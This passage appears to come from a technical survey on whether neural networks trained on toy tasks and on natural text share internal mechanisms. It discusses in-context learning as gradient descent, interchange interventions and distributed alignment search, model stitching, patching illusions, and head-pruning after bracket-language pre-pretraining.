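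To extend the toy result to natural data, one would have to show that a text-trained network runs gradient descent on a small implicit model. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, chosen from the middle or the end of LLaMa-7B, and found similar gaps. But in the toy construction the value matrix holds the initial guess and never changes, and the effect of learning appears in the tokens. The loss is also the squared error on the examples, not the language model's loss on its final output. Fine-tuning a value matrix is therefore a poor stand-in for the toy mechanism, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model. A better test would have to identify which activations hold the inputs, the targets and the errors, and then check whether changing an error alters the prediction as gradient descent requires.

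### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some later papers still assume the strong correspondence. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) uses it to derive a limit on how much additional demonstrations can teach a model. Other recent work has either added evidence against the correspondence or defended a weaker claim.

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared activations in newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families. Prompting and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations produced dissimilar attention outputs, especially in the middle layers. The two methods also differed in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With four AGNews examples, a Qwen3 model had similar accuracy with prompting (30.0%) and after fine-tuning (27.9%), but its calibration error was 0.13 with prompting and 0.52 after fine-tuning.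 Mishra et al. fine-tuned until convergence, so this again doesn't test a single pass.

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the activations that prompting produces, before fine-tuning them on the labels. With four examples from SST2, this raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.4%. So changing the weights can recover much of the benefit of a prompt, but ordinary gradient descent on the labels alone does not produce that change.

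The most general defence of a weaker correspondence comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a query alone, $A(C,x)$ the output when a context $C$ comes before it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP layer that follows. Ignoring the residual connection, the context has exactly the same effect as adding to $W$ the matrix

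$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

because multiplying this matrix by $A(x)$ gives $W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)$, which is what the context contributed. They extend the result to full transformer blocks, and confirmed it numerically in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

This equivalence holds with the softmax kept, but it also holds for any context and any weights, including random ones. An untrained network would pass the test perfectly, so passing it can't be evidence of anything the network has learned. The change in weights also differs from one query to the next. Dherin and colleagues state that the network never performs this update, and that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. They think their result is informative because of the form of the gradient, which measures what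 each new token adds. In toy regression, they also found that the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those of actual fine-tuning, but they report no such comparison for a model trained on text.

*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) presents a similar result for softmax attention. The output equals the prediction of a reference model after one step of gradient descent, but this reference model is a mathematical construct that acts on transformed inputs and is separate from the language model's own weights.

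Behavioural evidence has not settled the matter either. *The Alchemy of Thought* cites a 2025 finding that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as expected if the models learn from errors. But in its own experiments, in-context learning resembled both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. *When Context Sticks* (2026) lists induction heads and function vectors as further rival accounts.

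Some queries distinguish these algorithms better than others. In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), if the query is 3, one step of gradient descent predicts 3, copying the nearest example gives 4, and an exact linear fit gives 6. If the query is 1.5, an exact fit and the average of the two nearest examples both give 3, so a network that answers 3 could be using either.

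## Testing for the same causal structure

Two algorithms can give the same answer to a query but compute different intermediate values. Causal tests change an intermediate value inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the proposed algorithm. These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm faithfully summarises a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that the theory also covers activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods.

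### An algorithm as variables and arrows

Take the task "is (a equals b) the same as (c equals d)?" The answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables and compares them:

$$E_1=[a=b],\qquad E_2=[c=d],\qquad Y=[E_1=E_2]$$

Each bracket is true or false. We write this as a causal model by drawing arrows from $a$ and $b$ to $E_1$, from $c$ and $d$ to $E_2$, and from $E_1$ and $E_2$ to $Y$. Every variable has a rule that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and computing everything after it as usual.

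In an interchange intervention, the fixed value comes from a run on a second input, called the source. Suppose the base input is x,x,y,z. Then $E_1$ is true, $E_2$ is false and the answer is false. For the source p,q,r,r, $E_1$ is false, $E_2$ is true and the answer is also false. If we run the algorithm on the base but give $E_1$ its value from the source, both variables are false and the answer becomes true. Neither input produces this answer without the intervention, so keeping the base's answer or copying the source's would give the wrong result.

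Doing the same to a network requires an alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a small network by hand for this task. In a version adapted to letters, numbered by their place in the alphabet, the first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,c-d),\quad h_4=\max(0,d-c)$$

If $a$ equals $b$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The alignment map therefore assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $E_1$, which it counts as true when they are equal, and treats $h_3$ and $h_4$ likewise for $E_2$. With $D_1=h_1+h_2$ and $D_2=h_3+h_4$, the rest of the network computes

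$$y=\max\big(0,\ |D_1-D_2|-0.99\,(D_1+D_2)\big)$$

and $y=0$ means true.

| Run | $h_1,h_2$ | $h_3,h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base x,x,y,z | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source p,q,r,r | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base with the source's $h_1,h_2$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | true |

The network passes this swap.

The same test works with names in sentences. The base prompt could be "Anna has a doctor named Anna, and Ben has a doctor named Carl. True or false: both patients share a name with their doctor, or neither does." The answer is false. In the source prompt, Dora's doctor is named Emil and Fay's doctor is named Fay, so the answer is also false. If a language model uses the algorithm, some part of its activations should record whether the first patient and doctor share a name. When we replace that part with its value from the source run, the model should answer "true".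 Those activations may be very different from $h_1$ and $h_2$, but the algorithm and the predicted change are the same.

### Why a lookup table fails

A lookup table that stores an answer for every combination of four symbols has the same inputs and outputs as the algorithm, but its only intermediate state is the row it has found. The table outputs false whether we replace that row with the source's row or leave it alone, while the predicted answer is true.

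A lookup table still fails if we swap only part of its state. Suppose a network has one neuron per row of the table, only the matching neuron is active, and the answer is true if that neuron's weight is positive. If we swap any linear part of these activations, the resulting score is $g(\text{base})+k(\text{source})$, where $g$ depends only on the base and $k$ only on the source. Take two bases, $b$ with an equal second pair and $b'$ with an unequal one, and two sources, $s$ with an equal first pair and $s'$ with an unequal one. The algorithm predicts true for $(b,s)$ and $(b',s')$, and false for $(b,s')$ and $(b',s)$. The two scores that should be positive have the same sum as the two that should not, so at least one of the four predictions must fail. If the four combinations are equally common, the lookup table passes at most 75% of the swaps.

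If we described the algorithm as a single step, without $E_1$ and $E_2$, there would be nothing to swap, and both the hand-built network and the lookup table would pass.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For one variable $V$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

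Here $D$ is a set of base and source pairs. $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer on base $b$ when $V$ takes its value from source $s$, and $N_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer when the activations assigned to $V$ come from its run on $s$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. Researchers can also swap several variables at once, each from its own source. There are usually too many pairs to test, so they use a sample.

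### Learning the alignment map

The neurons of the hand-built network line up neatly with the variables, but those of a trained network may not. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "$p$ and $q$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs turned through 20 degrees:

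$$h_1=0.94p-0.34q,\qquad h_2=0.34p+0.94q$$

The answer is true if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. Suppose we assign $h_1$ to $p$, then take the base (0,1) and the source (1,1). Giving the base the source's value of $p$ should make the answer true. But the source's $h_1$ is 0.60 and the base's $h_2$ is 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer stays false. If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly $p$ and $q$, and every swap gives the expected answer.

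Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, the network continues from

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0Rh_b+P_1Rh_s\big)$$

where $R$ rotates the activations, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps the rest. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and, in the standard version, the number of coordinates. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

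Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task, with random vectors as the objects, and tested three algorithms. With 16 neurons per layer and eight of the rotated coordinates in use, the IIAs were:

| Intermediate variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
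| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Chance is about 0.5. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60 for both equalities, so the rotation made a large difference. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation, so they may be optimistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the later practice of measuring IIA on new swaps.

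They also tested BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. DAS found a part of layer 9 that behaved as a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation, learned inside that part, split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT was storing the two words separately there. The same check on the equality network gave only 0.51, so that network had stored the relation rather than the objects.

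A toy network and a language model could differ in how they detect a repeated name. One might store only "same name", while the other stores "Anna" and "Anna" and compares them later. Swapping the whole stored part will have the predicted effect in both cases, so to distinguish them, a researcher has to look for a smaller part that, when swapped, changes only one of the names.

### A criterion for toy and natural data

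Under the criterion these tools provide, a toy-trained and a text-trained network share a mechanism if the same algorithm with intermediate variables passes the interchange test in both, using alignment maps of the same restricted kind. For example, the maps might have to be rotations that assign at most eight coordinates to each variable. The maps can differ between the networks, but the researcher should choose the restriction before seeing the results.

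The researcher runs each network on its own inputs and compares it with the proposed algorithm. This avoids having to pair a string of symbols with a sentence, which representation similarity requires. However, someone has to propose the algorithm first, and Congruity does not require one.

As with IOI, success on template prompts is weak evidence of what the network does on ordinary text, so the researcher would also have to find natural passages where the same variables apply and make the swaps there.

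### Stitching and patching between networks

Researchers can also compare two networks without proposing an algorithm, by feeding the activations of one into the other. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method, model stitching, in 2015, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recounts. If $f_{\le i}$ is the first network up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ is the second network after layer $j$, the stitched network is

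$$h(x)=g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

where $T$ is a stitching layer that converts one set of activations into the other. Both networks usually stay frozen while $T$ learns from the correct labels or from the second network's outputs, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). High accuracy means that the second network can work with what the first supplies.

High accuracy after stitching two networks together does not mean that the joined layers were at the same stage of processing. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could be highly accurate when a stitching layer connected a late layer of one to a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the stitching layer finds other activations that happen to give similar results, instead of the ones the second network normally has at that point.

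The equality task shows how this could happen. Suppose the first network has already computed the answer and stores it in one neuron, $t$, as 1 or 0. Let $u$ be the second network's early activations for x,x,y,y, and $v$ its early activations for x,x,y,z. The stitching layer can compute $tu+(1-t)v$. The second network then gives the right answer every time, even if the first network is a lookup table.

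A flexible stitching layer can also do computation that the first network has not done. If the first network passes on only the four objects, a stitching layer with several layers can learn to compare them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore requires a stitching layer with limited capacity. Stitching from an untrained network is a useful control, because good accuracy in that case must come largely from the stitching layer and the second network.

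Transferring one variable is more informative than transferring a whole layer. A researcher could run the toy network on p,q,r,r and the language model on the sentence about Anna and Ben, then use a learned map to replace only the language model's first-equality variable with the toy network's. The model should switch to "true". Copying the toy network's answer wouldn't produce this switch, because that answer is "false". The map still has to be simple, since a flexible one could take p and q from the toy network and compare them itself. A linear map can't do this, because it can only add a contribution from p to a contribution from q.

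*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) transfers activations between two networks in both directions and can restrict the transfer to particular kinds of information. Grant used it to show that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on the task. Testing both directions matters because a language model might be able to use a toy network's variable without having an equivalent that the toy network could use.

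### Several algorithms in one network

The criterion is whether one algorithm fits both networks, but other algorithms may fit as well. In the small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to map their two candidate algorithms onto the network, all with an IIA of 1, even after discarding redundant mappings. For instance, XOR could be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These have different intermediate variables, so they are different mechanisms at that level of detail.

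The problem was worse in larger networks. When each of the two hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which fits the idea that a network that has to compute more functions has less spare capacity for accidental matches.

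That result offers some hope for language models, which have to do many things at once. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They searched the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

If the aim is to predict or control a network, any of several explanations might do. Uniqueness matters more for a claim that two networks share a mechanism. Suppose algorithms A and B both fit the toy network, but only B fits the language model. A researcher who tested only B would report a match, and one who tested only A would report a difference. Testing every plausible algorithm in both networks would show that B fits both, while A fits only the toy network.

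### Maps that are too flexible

A lookup table can pass the interchange test if the alignment map is flexible enough. For example, a table for the equality task with only the symbols 0 and 1 has 16 rows. The alignment map can relabel each row from $(a,b,c,d)$ to $(E_1,a,c,d)$ without losing information, because $b$ follows from $a$ and $E_1$. The base 0,0,0,1 becomes (true,0,0,1), and in the source 0,1,1,1, $E_1$ is false. Swapping that value into the base gives (false,0,0,1), the label of row 0,1,0,1. The table's answer for that row is true, as predicted. Every other swap of $E_1$ works too, so the table passes even though only the relabelling compares $a$ with $b$.

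Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. If the alignment map can be any reversible function and four other conditions hold, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must give different activations for different inputs. For every possible answer, each layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

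The theorem proves only that a map exists, so they also trained maps to test whether one could be found from limited data. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks of adjustable size. On the equality task, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% in a network with random weights. On IOI, they used an algorithm whose single intermediate variable is the order in which the names repeat. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly in untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but its IIA was nearly perfect throughout training.

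With rotations as the alignment maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the 410-million-parameter model rose as the model learned the task. This makes IIA look more like a measure of the model's own computation. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify that interpretation, and IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

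Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already tested DAS on untrained networks. Rotations could not raise IIA in small networks, but they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because some of so many random directions will have the desired effect. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also imitate a proposed variable by linking causally unrelated features, and that more expressive maps increase this risk. In one test, such a map let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

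Restricting the map, however, can make the criterion reject a real match. In the trained equality network, rotations mostly failed to recover the equality variables by the third layer, while non-linear maps still recovered them. The criterion will wrongly reject a match if a toy network stores a variable along a line and a language model stores it along a curve.

Geiger, Harding and Icard relate the problem to an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Philosophers proposed that it was enough for some mapping to exist from physical states to computational states, but many later concluded from "triviality arguments" that the mapping had to meet stricter conditions. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that lax maps can lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and they think generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which maps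 to allow.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, IIA was low. Their earlier maps had generalised to new prompts but apparently not to new names, which a map for "the order in which the names repeat" should handle. The criterion should therefore also require that the map work on symbols or names it was not trained on, and that it do much better on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same size.

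### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

A linear swap can also create a route to the answer that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have values $(x,0,x)$, and its output is $2h_2+h_3$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

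If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden units are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). Swapping only the direction that mixes the first two units equally gives (3,2,1), and the output is $2\times2+1=5$, which matches the source. The variation along this direction came from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, but the swap turned it into activity in the second unit, which is otherwise dormant. This makes the direction look as if it carries the number.

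"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" tests for the same effect in GPT-2 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that carry the order of the names. The main measure is how much of the model's preference for the correct name a patch removes. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses. The paper also repeats each patch after removing the direction's nullspace component, the part that the following weights ignore.

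| Patch in layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the nullspace part, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the first is an illusion and the second is faithful to the model's computation.

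In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the nullspace test would also reject the correct solution in the copying network. Swapping the third unit gives an output of 5, as it should, but without that direction's nullspace part the output is only 1.8. They argue that the MLP result is a fact about the geometry of the activations and should not be called an illusion. They also consider flipping 4% of the answers a failure to find anything, since DAS often scores far higher. The other measure can be high even when little has changed. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference for that name without changing the answer.

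Makelov and colleagues anticipated the last point. Several components often contribute to one signal, so a patch that removes half of the preference can matter even if it rarely by itself flips the answer. They also acknowledge that rotating the hidden units of the copying network would swap the roles of its directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

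Wu and colleagues are right that the nullspace test can't settle the matter by itself. The result of patching the whole MLP layer is harder to explain away. Replacing all the layer's activations with those from the other prompt doesn't reduce the preference, yet changing them along one direction removes almost half of it. The layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their argument implies. The one-direction patch more likely produces a combination of activations that neither prompt would produce.

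A dormant pathway may be as good as an active one for controlling a model, but it is a false positive for someone asking which mechanism the model uses on natural data. A researcher who finds a toy network's variable in a language model should therefore also patch the whole component, and suspect a dormant pathway if patching one direction has an effect that patching the whole component does not.

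### What a score below 100% supports

An IIA of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicts the network's behaviour under every swap tested. Trained networks rarely reach this score. Wu and colleagues treat a higher score as a reason to trust the algorithm more as a stand-in for the network. This is reasonable, but a score of 90% could mean the algorithm makes a few errors on every kind of input or fails completely on one kind.

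*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method for finding which inputs a proposed algorithm accounts for. The method links two inputs if swapping the variable's value between them has the predicted effect in both directions, then looks for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked. The algorithm describes the network well within such a group, but the leftover inputs need another explanation. Comparing these groups is useful because a toy network and a language model might both score 90% but fail on quite different inputs.

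The score also depends on the choice of swaps. The equality task has four kinds, and two useless strategies, leaving the base's answer unchanged and copying the source's answer, pass many of them.

| First pair in source and base | Second pair in source and base | Keep the base's answer | Copy the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation | Same relation | Right | Right |
| Same relation | Different relation | Right | Wrong |
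| Different relation | Same relation | Wrong | Right |
| Different relation | Different relation | Wrong | Wrong |

If all four kinds are equally common, each strategy scores 50%. But if the second pair has the same relation in the source as in the base in nine swaps out of ten, copying the source's answer scores 90%. Any network that solves the task, even a lookup table, can pass those swaps. The last kind, such as x,x,y,z with p,q,r,r, is the only one on which both strategies fail, so researchers should report results on it separately.

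Wu and colleagues similarly criticize another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, so it probably won't work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend learning the map from many examples and testing it on different ones.

A low score is also hard to interpret. When *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to swap the carry in written addition, the answer changed as predicted on at most 12.5% of new problems. The models may not use a separate carry variable, or they may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Running the same search on a network known to contain the variable would show whether the method can detect it.

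## Ablation and the reuse of components

An interchange intervention compares a network with a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does with ordinary text. A simpler question is whether a network uses the same components for the toy task and for text. Researchers find the components the network needs for the toy task, remove them, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. Removing almost any components does some damage, so they also remove the same number of other components for comparison. If removing the toy-task components does more harm, the network apparently reuses them for text.

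The argument requires a single network that handles both kinds of data, such as one produced by pre-pretraining.

### Training on brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of Pythia-160M first on one of four artificial languages and then on C4, a large collection of web text. Three of the languages consist of brackets. 1-Dyck has one type of bracket, as in `((()))`. k-Dyck has several types, which must nest properly, as in `([{}])`. In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must close, but pairs may cross, as in `([{])}`. The fourth repeats a string, as in `123123`.

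They expected the best results from a language that has hierarchical structure, as English does, and that transformers can learn well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. They say k-Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions. Checking a k-Shuffle Dyck string only requires counting the open brackets of each type, whereas checking a k-Dyck string also requires tracking the order in which they opened.

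The second stage was always 10,000 training steps, or about 665 million tokens of web text. For k-Shuffle Dyck, the first stage that gave the best results on text was the shortest one tried, 500 steps or roughly 30 million tokens. The table gives results for each language at its best first-stage length, along with several controls. The grammar test presents pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", and counts how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The last column is the loss on the second copy of a list of words that appears twice in a passage.

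| First stage | Loss on web text | Grammar test | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| Repeated strings | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 |

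Training first on k-Shuffle Dyck lowers the loss only slightly, but does so on 99.8% of the test documents. A network with a billion parameters trained this way reached the final loss of ordinary training after 1.10 billion tokens instead of 1.63 billion. Training first on the random strings made the loss worse, so not every first stage helps.

The grammar results are less convincing. The gain from k-Shuffle Dyck is 0.8 percentage points, while scores vary by 0.7 points with it and 1.1 points without it. Even a network trained first on random strings scored slightly above the network with no first stage.

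Hu and colleagues also tested whether the rule of k-Shuffle Dyck mattered or only its short-range statistics. They fitted models that predict each bracket from the previous zero, one or two brackets, and used them to generate imitations of the original data. The imitations have similar local statistics, but nothing ensures that an opening bracket is closed later. Imitations from models that used more context worked better, but all three worked less well than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, so the rule contributes something that the short-range statistics do not.

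### Pruning the bracket network

To find out whether the network reused its bracket mechanism, Hu and colleagues first looked for the heads it needed for brackets. They did this after the k-Shuffle Dyck stage, before the network had seen any English. Their pruning algorithm removes heads while keeping the loss on brackets as low as possible, and they stopped it when half of the heads were gone. They then trained the complete network on web text. After this training, they removed the half that the network had not needed for brackets, replacing each removed head's output with its average.

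They compared this network with one that kept only the other half of the heads and one that kept a random half. This network had a lower loss on text and did better on grammar than either. If the bracket heads were no different from the others, the chance of so large an advantage over random halves would be far below 0.001. But the network with the bracket heads still did worse than the complete network, so other heads also contribute to predicting text.

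About 27% of the grammar test's examples concern morphology, the forms of words, and the rest concern syntax and meaning. Keeping only the bracket heads lowered the morphology score much more than the score for syntax and meaning, as one would expect if these heads mostly handle sentence structure. But the bracket stage had also improved the morphology score in the complete network, so some of its benefit must reach heads outside the bracket set, or other parts of the network.

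### Important for both tasks, but perhaps for different reasons

The pruning result shows that heads needed for brackets remained important after 10,000 steps of training on English, but not that they still compute the same thing. A head that once attended to an unclosed bracket might now attend to the subject of a verb, which is a similar task, or to the previous comma, which is a different one. Removing the head would hurt the network's performance in either case.

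Some heads may also be useful for almost any sequence. A previous-token head, for example, can help with brackets, English and computer code. Suppose that five of Pythia-160M's 144 heads are general-purpose heads like this, and that the network does badly if it loses even one. Pruning on brackets would keep all five, so the discarded half would have none. A random half would include all five only about 3% of the time. The bracket heads would therefore do better than nearly every random half, and the discarded half would do worst, even if nothing the network had learned specifically for brackets was useful for English. A tiny p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but it wouldn't rule out an explanation based on general-purpose heads.

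The random sets could also differ from the bracket set in which layers their heads come from. If pruning on brackets keeps more heads in layers that matter for everything, removing the bracket heads will do more damage than removing random ones for that reason alone. Hu and colleagues matched the random sets to the bracket set by number of heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* describes a stricter comparison for induction heads, which removes as many random heads from each layer as there were induction heads removed from it.

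A better control would start from the same initial weights, train only on web text, and keep the same half of the heads. If that half again outperformed random halves by as much, those heads would have become important without the brackets, perhaps because of their position or initial weights. If it had no advantage, the bracket stage must have made them important.

Even then, more of the later learning might happen in whichever heads learned something first, regardless of what they learned. The repeated strings can be used to check this, because copying them requires attention heads but training on them did not lower the loss on English. If the heads needed for copying remained just as important on English, then a head's continued importance would be weak evidence that its mechanism was useful.

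To find out whether the bracket heads compute the same thing on both kinds of data, a researcher would have to test the same variable in both. For example, they could locate the part of the heads' output that records which brackets are open, then swap it between an English sentence with an open parenthesis and one without. If the network started or stopped predicting a closing parenthesis to match, that would establish reuse for parentheses. The claim about grammar would need a similar test with, say, a verb whose object has not yet appeared.

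### Whether well-scaled weights are enough

A network learns poorly if its initial weights are much too large or too small. Toy training might therefore help a network learn text just by leaving its weights at a better scale, without passing on any mechanism.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tested this on T5-Small, a model with 60 million parameters. They fine-tuned it from various starting points on six tasks, including summarising news and answering questions about a passage. They scored each starting point by how much of the benefit of ordinary training on text it provided:

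$$\frac{\text{performance from this start} - \text{performance from random weights}}{\text{performance after training on text} - \text{performance from random weights}}$$

Training on the artificial task of removing repeated tokens from a random string, turning *a a c b a b* into *a c b*, provided 65% of the benefit on average. Random weights that matched only the mean and standard deviation of each trained weight matrix or other set of parameters provided 39%, three fifths of what the task itself had provided. Changing only the initial value of the layer-norm parameters before the attention layers in an untrained network provided 21%.

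Redrawing the weights at random erases any mechanism that depends on how they are arranged. Better performance after toy training is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism has carried over. A mechanism might account for the gap between 39% and 65%, but Wu, Li and Liang point out that a better choice of random weights might close it.

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on small transformers. They trained each network on an artificial task, shuffled the trained weights within each layer, and then trained it on a second task. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The table shows accuracy on the second task, using the artificial task that helped most in each case. The last column shows the share of the improvement over random weights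 that remained after shuffling.

| Second task | Random weights | Shuffled weights | Trained weights | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an item from a long list | 11.3% | 17.2% | 98.9% | 7% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 61.0% | 87.8% | 7% |
| Addition with reversed digits | 76.4% | 82.9% | 90.1% | 47% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 72% |
| Predicting a token in a story | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.6% | 64% |

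For recall, nearly all the improvement depends on the exact arrangement of the weights. But for stories, the only case that involves English, most of the improvement survived shuffling. That improvement was only 1.4 points, so the 64% is a rough figure. The stories are also simple ones that a language model wrote for early readers.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) extended this work to web text and to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. As little as 2.1 million tokens of artificial data let a smaller model reach its usual loss with 55% of the web text. They conclude that rescaled weights cannot explain the benefits of artificial data. But their shuffling test covered only algorithmic tasks, and the earlier result for stories gives reason to doubt that the conclusion holds for English.

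Scale seems less able to explain the pruning result of Hu and colleagues, because a better scale for whole layers would not favor any particular set of heads. However, bracket training may have left larger weights in the heads it used than in the others, and training on English may then have built on those heads. Shuffling the weights within each head before the switch to English would test this, since each head would keep its scale but lose what it had learned. If the bracket heads still became the important ones, their scale would be enough to explain why.

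### Masking heads with a known job

Evidence of reuse is stronger when researchers know what the heads do on the toy task. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) gave T5-base, already pretrained on text, English sentences to rearrange according to random rules. Each rule applies to one grammatical relation. For example, a rule that reverses the order for objects turns "Mary saw a cat" into "a cat Mary saw". The rules come before the sentence in the input, and the model has to work out the grammar itself.

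Some heads attend from a word to the rule for its grammatical role. For example, head 6 in layer 10 attends from "cat", the object, to the rule for objects. To count as a look-up head for a relation, a head had to attend to the right rule in more than 70% of the cases where it gave at least half of its attention to one position.

Lindemann and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on ten new tasks of the same sort, with trainable vectors in the input instead of written rules. They then blocked the relevant look-up heads from attending to those vectors, leaving the rest of their attention unchanged. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on average, whereas blocking random look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. Random look-up heads are a more informative comparison than arbitrary heads because they do the same kind of job as the relevant ones and differ only in which relation they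 serve.

Three further tasks were closer to real editing, with 100 training examples each.

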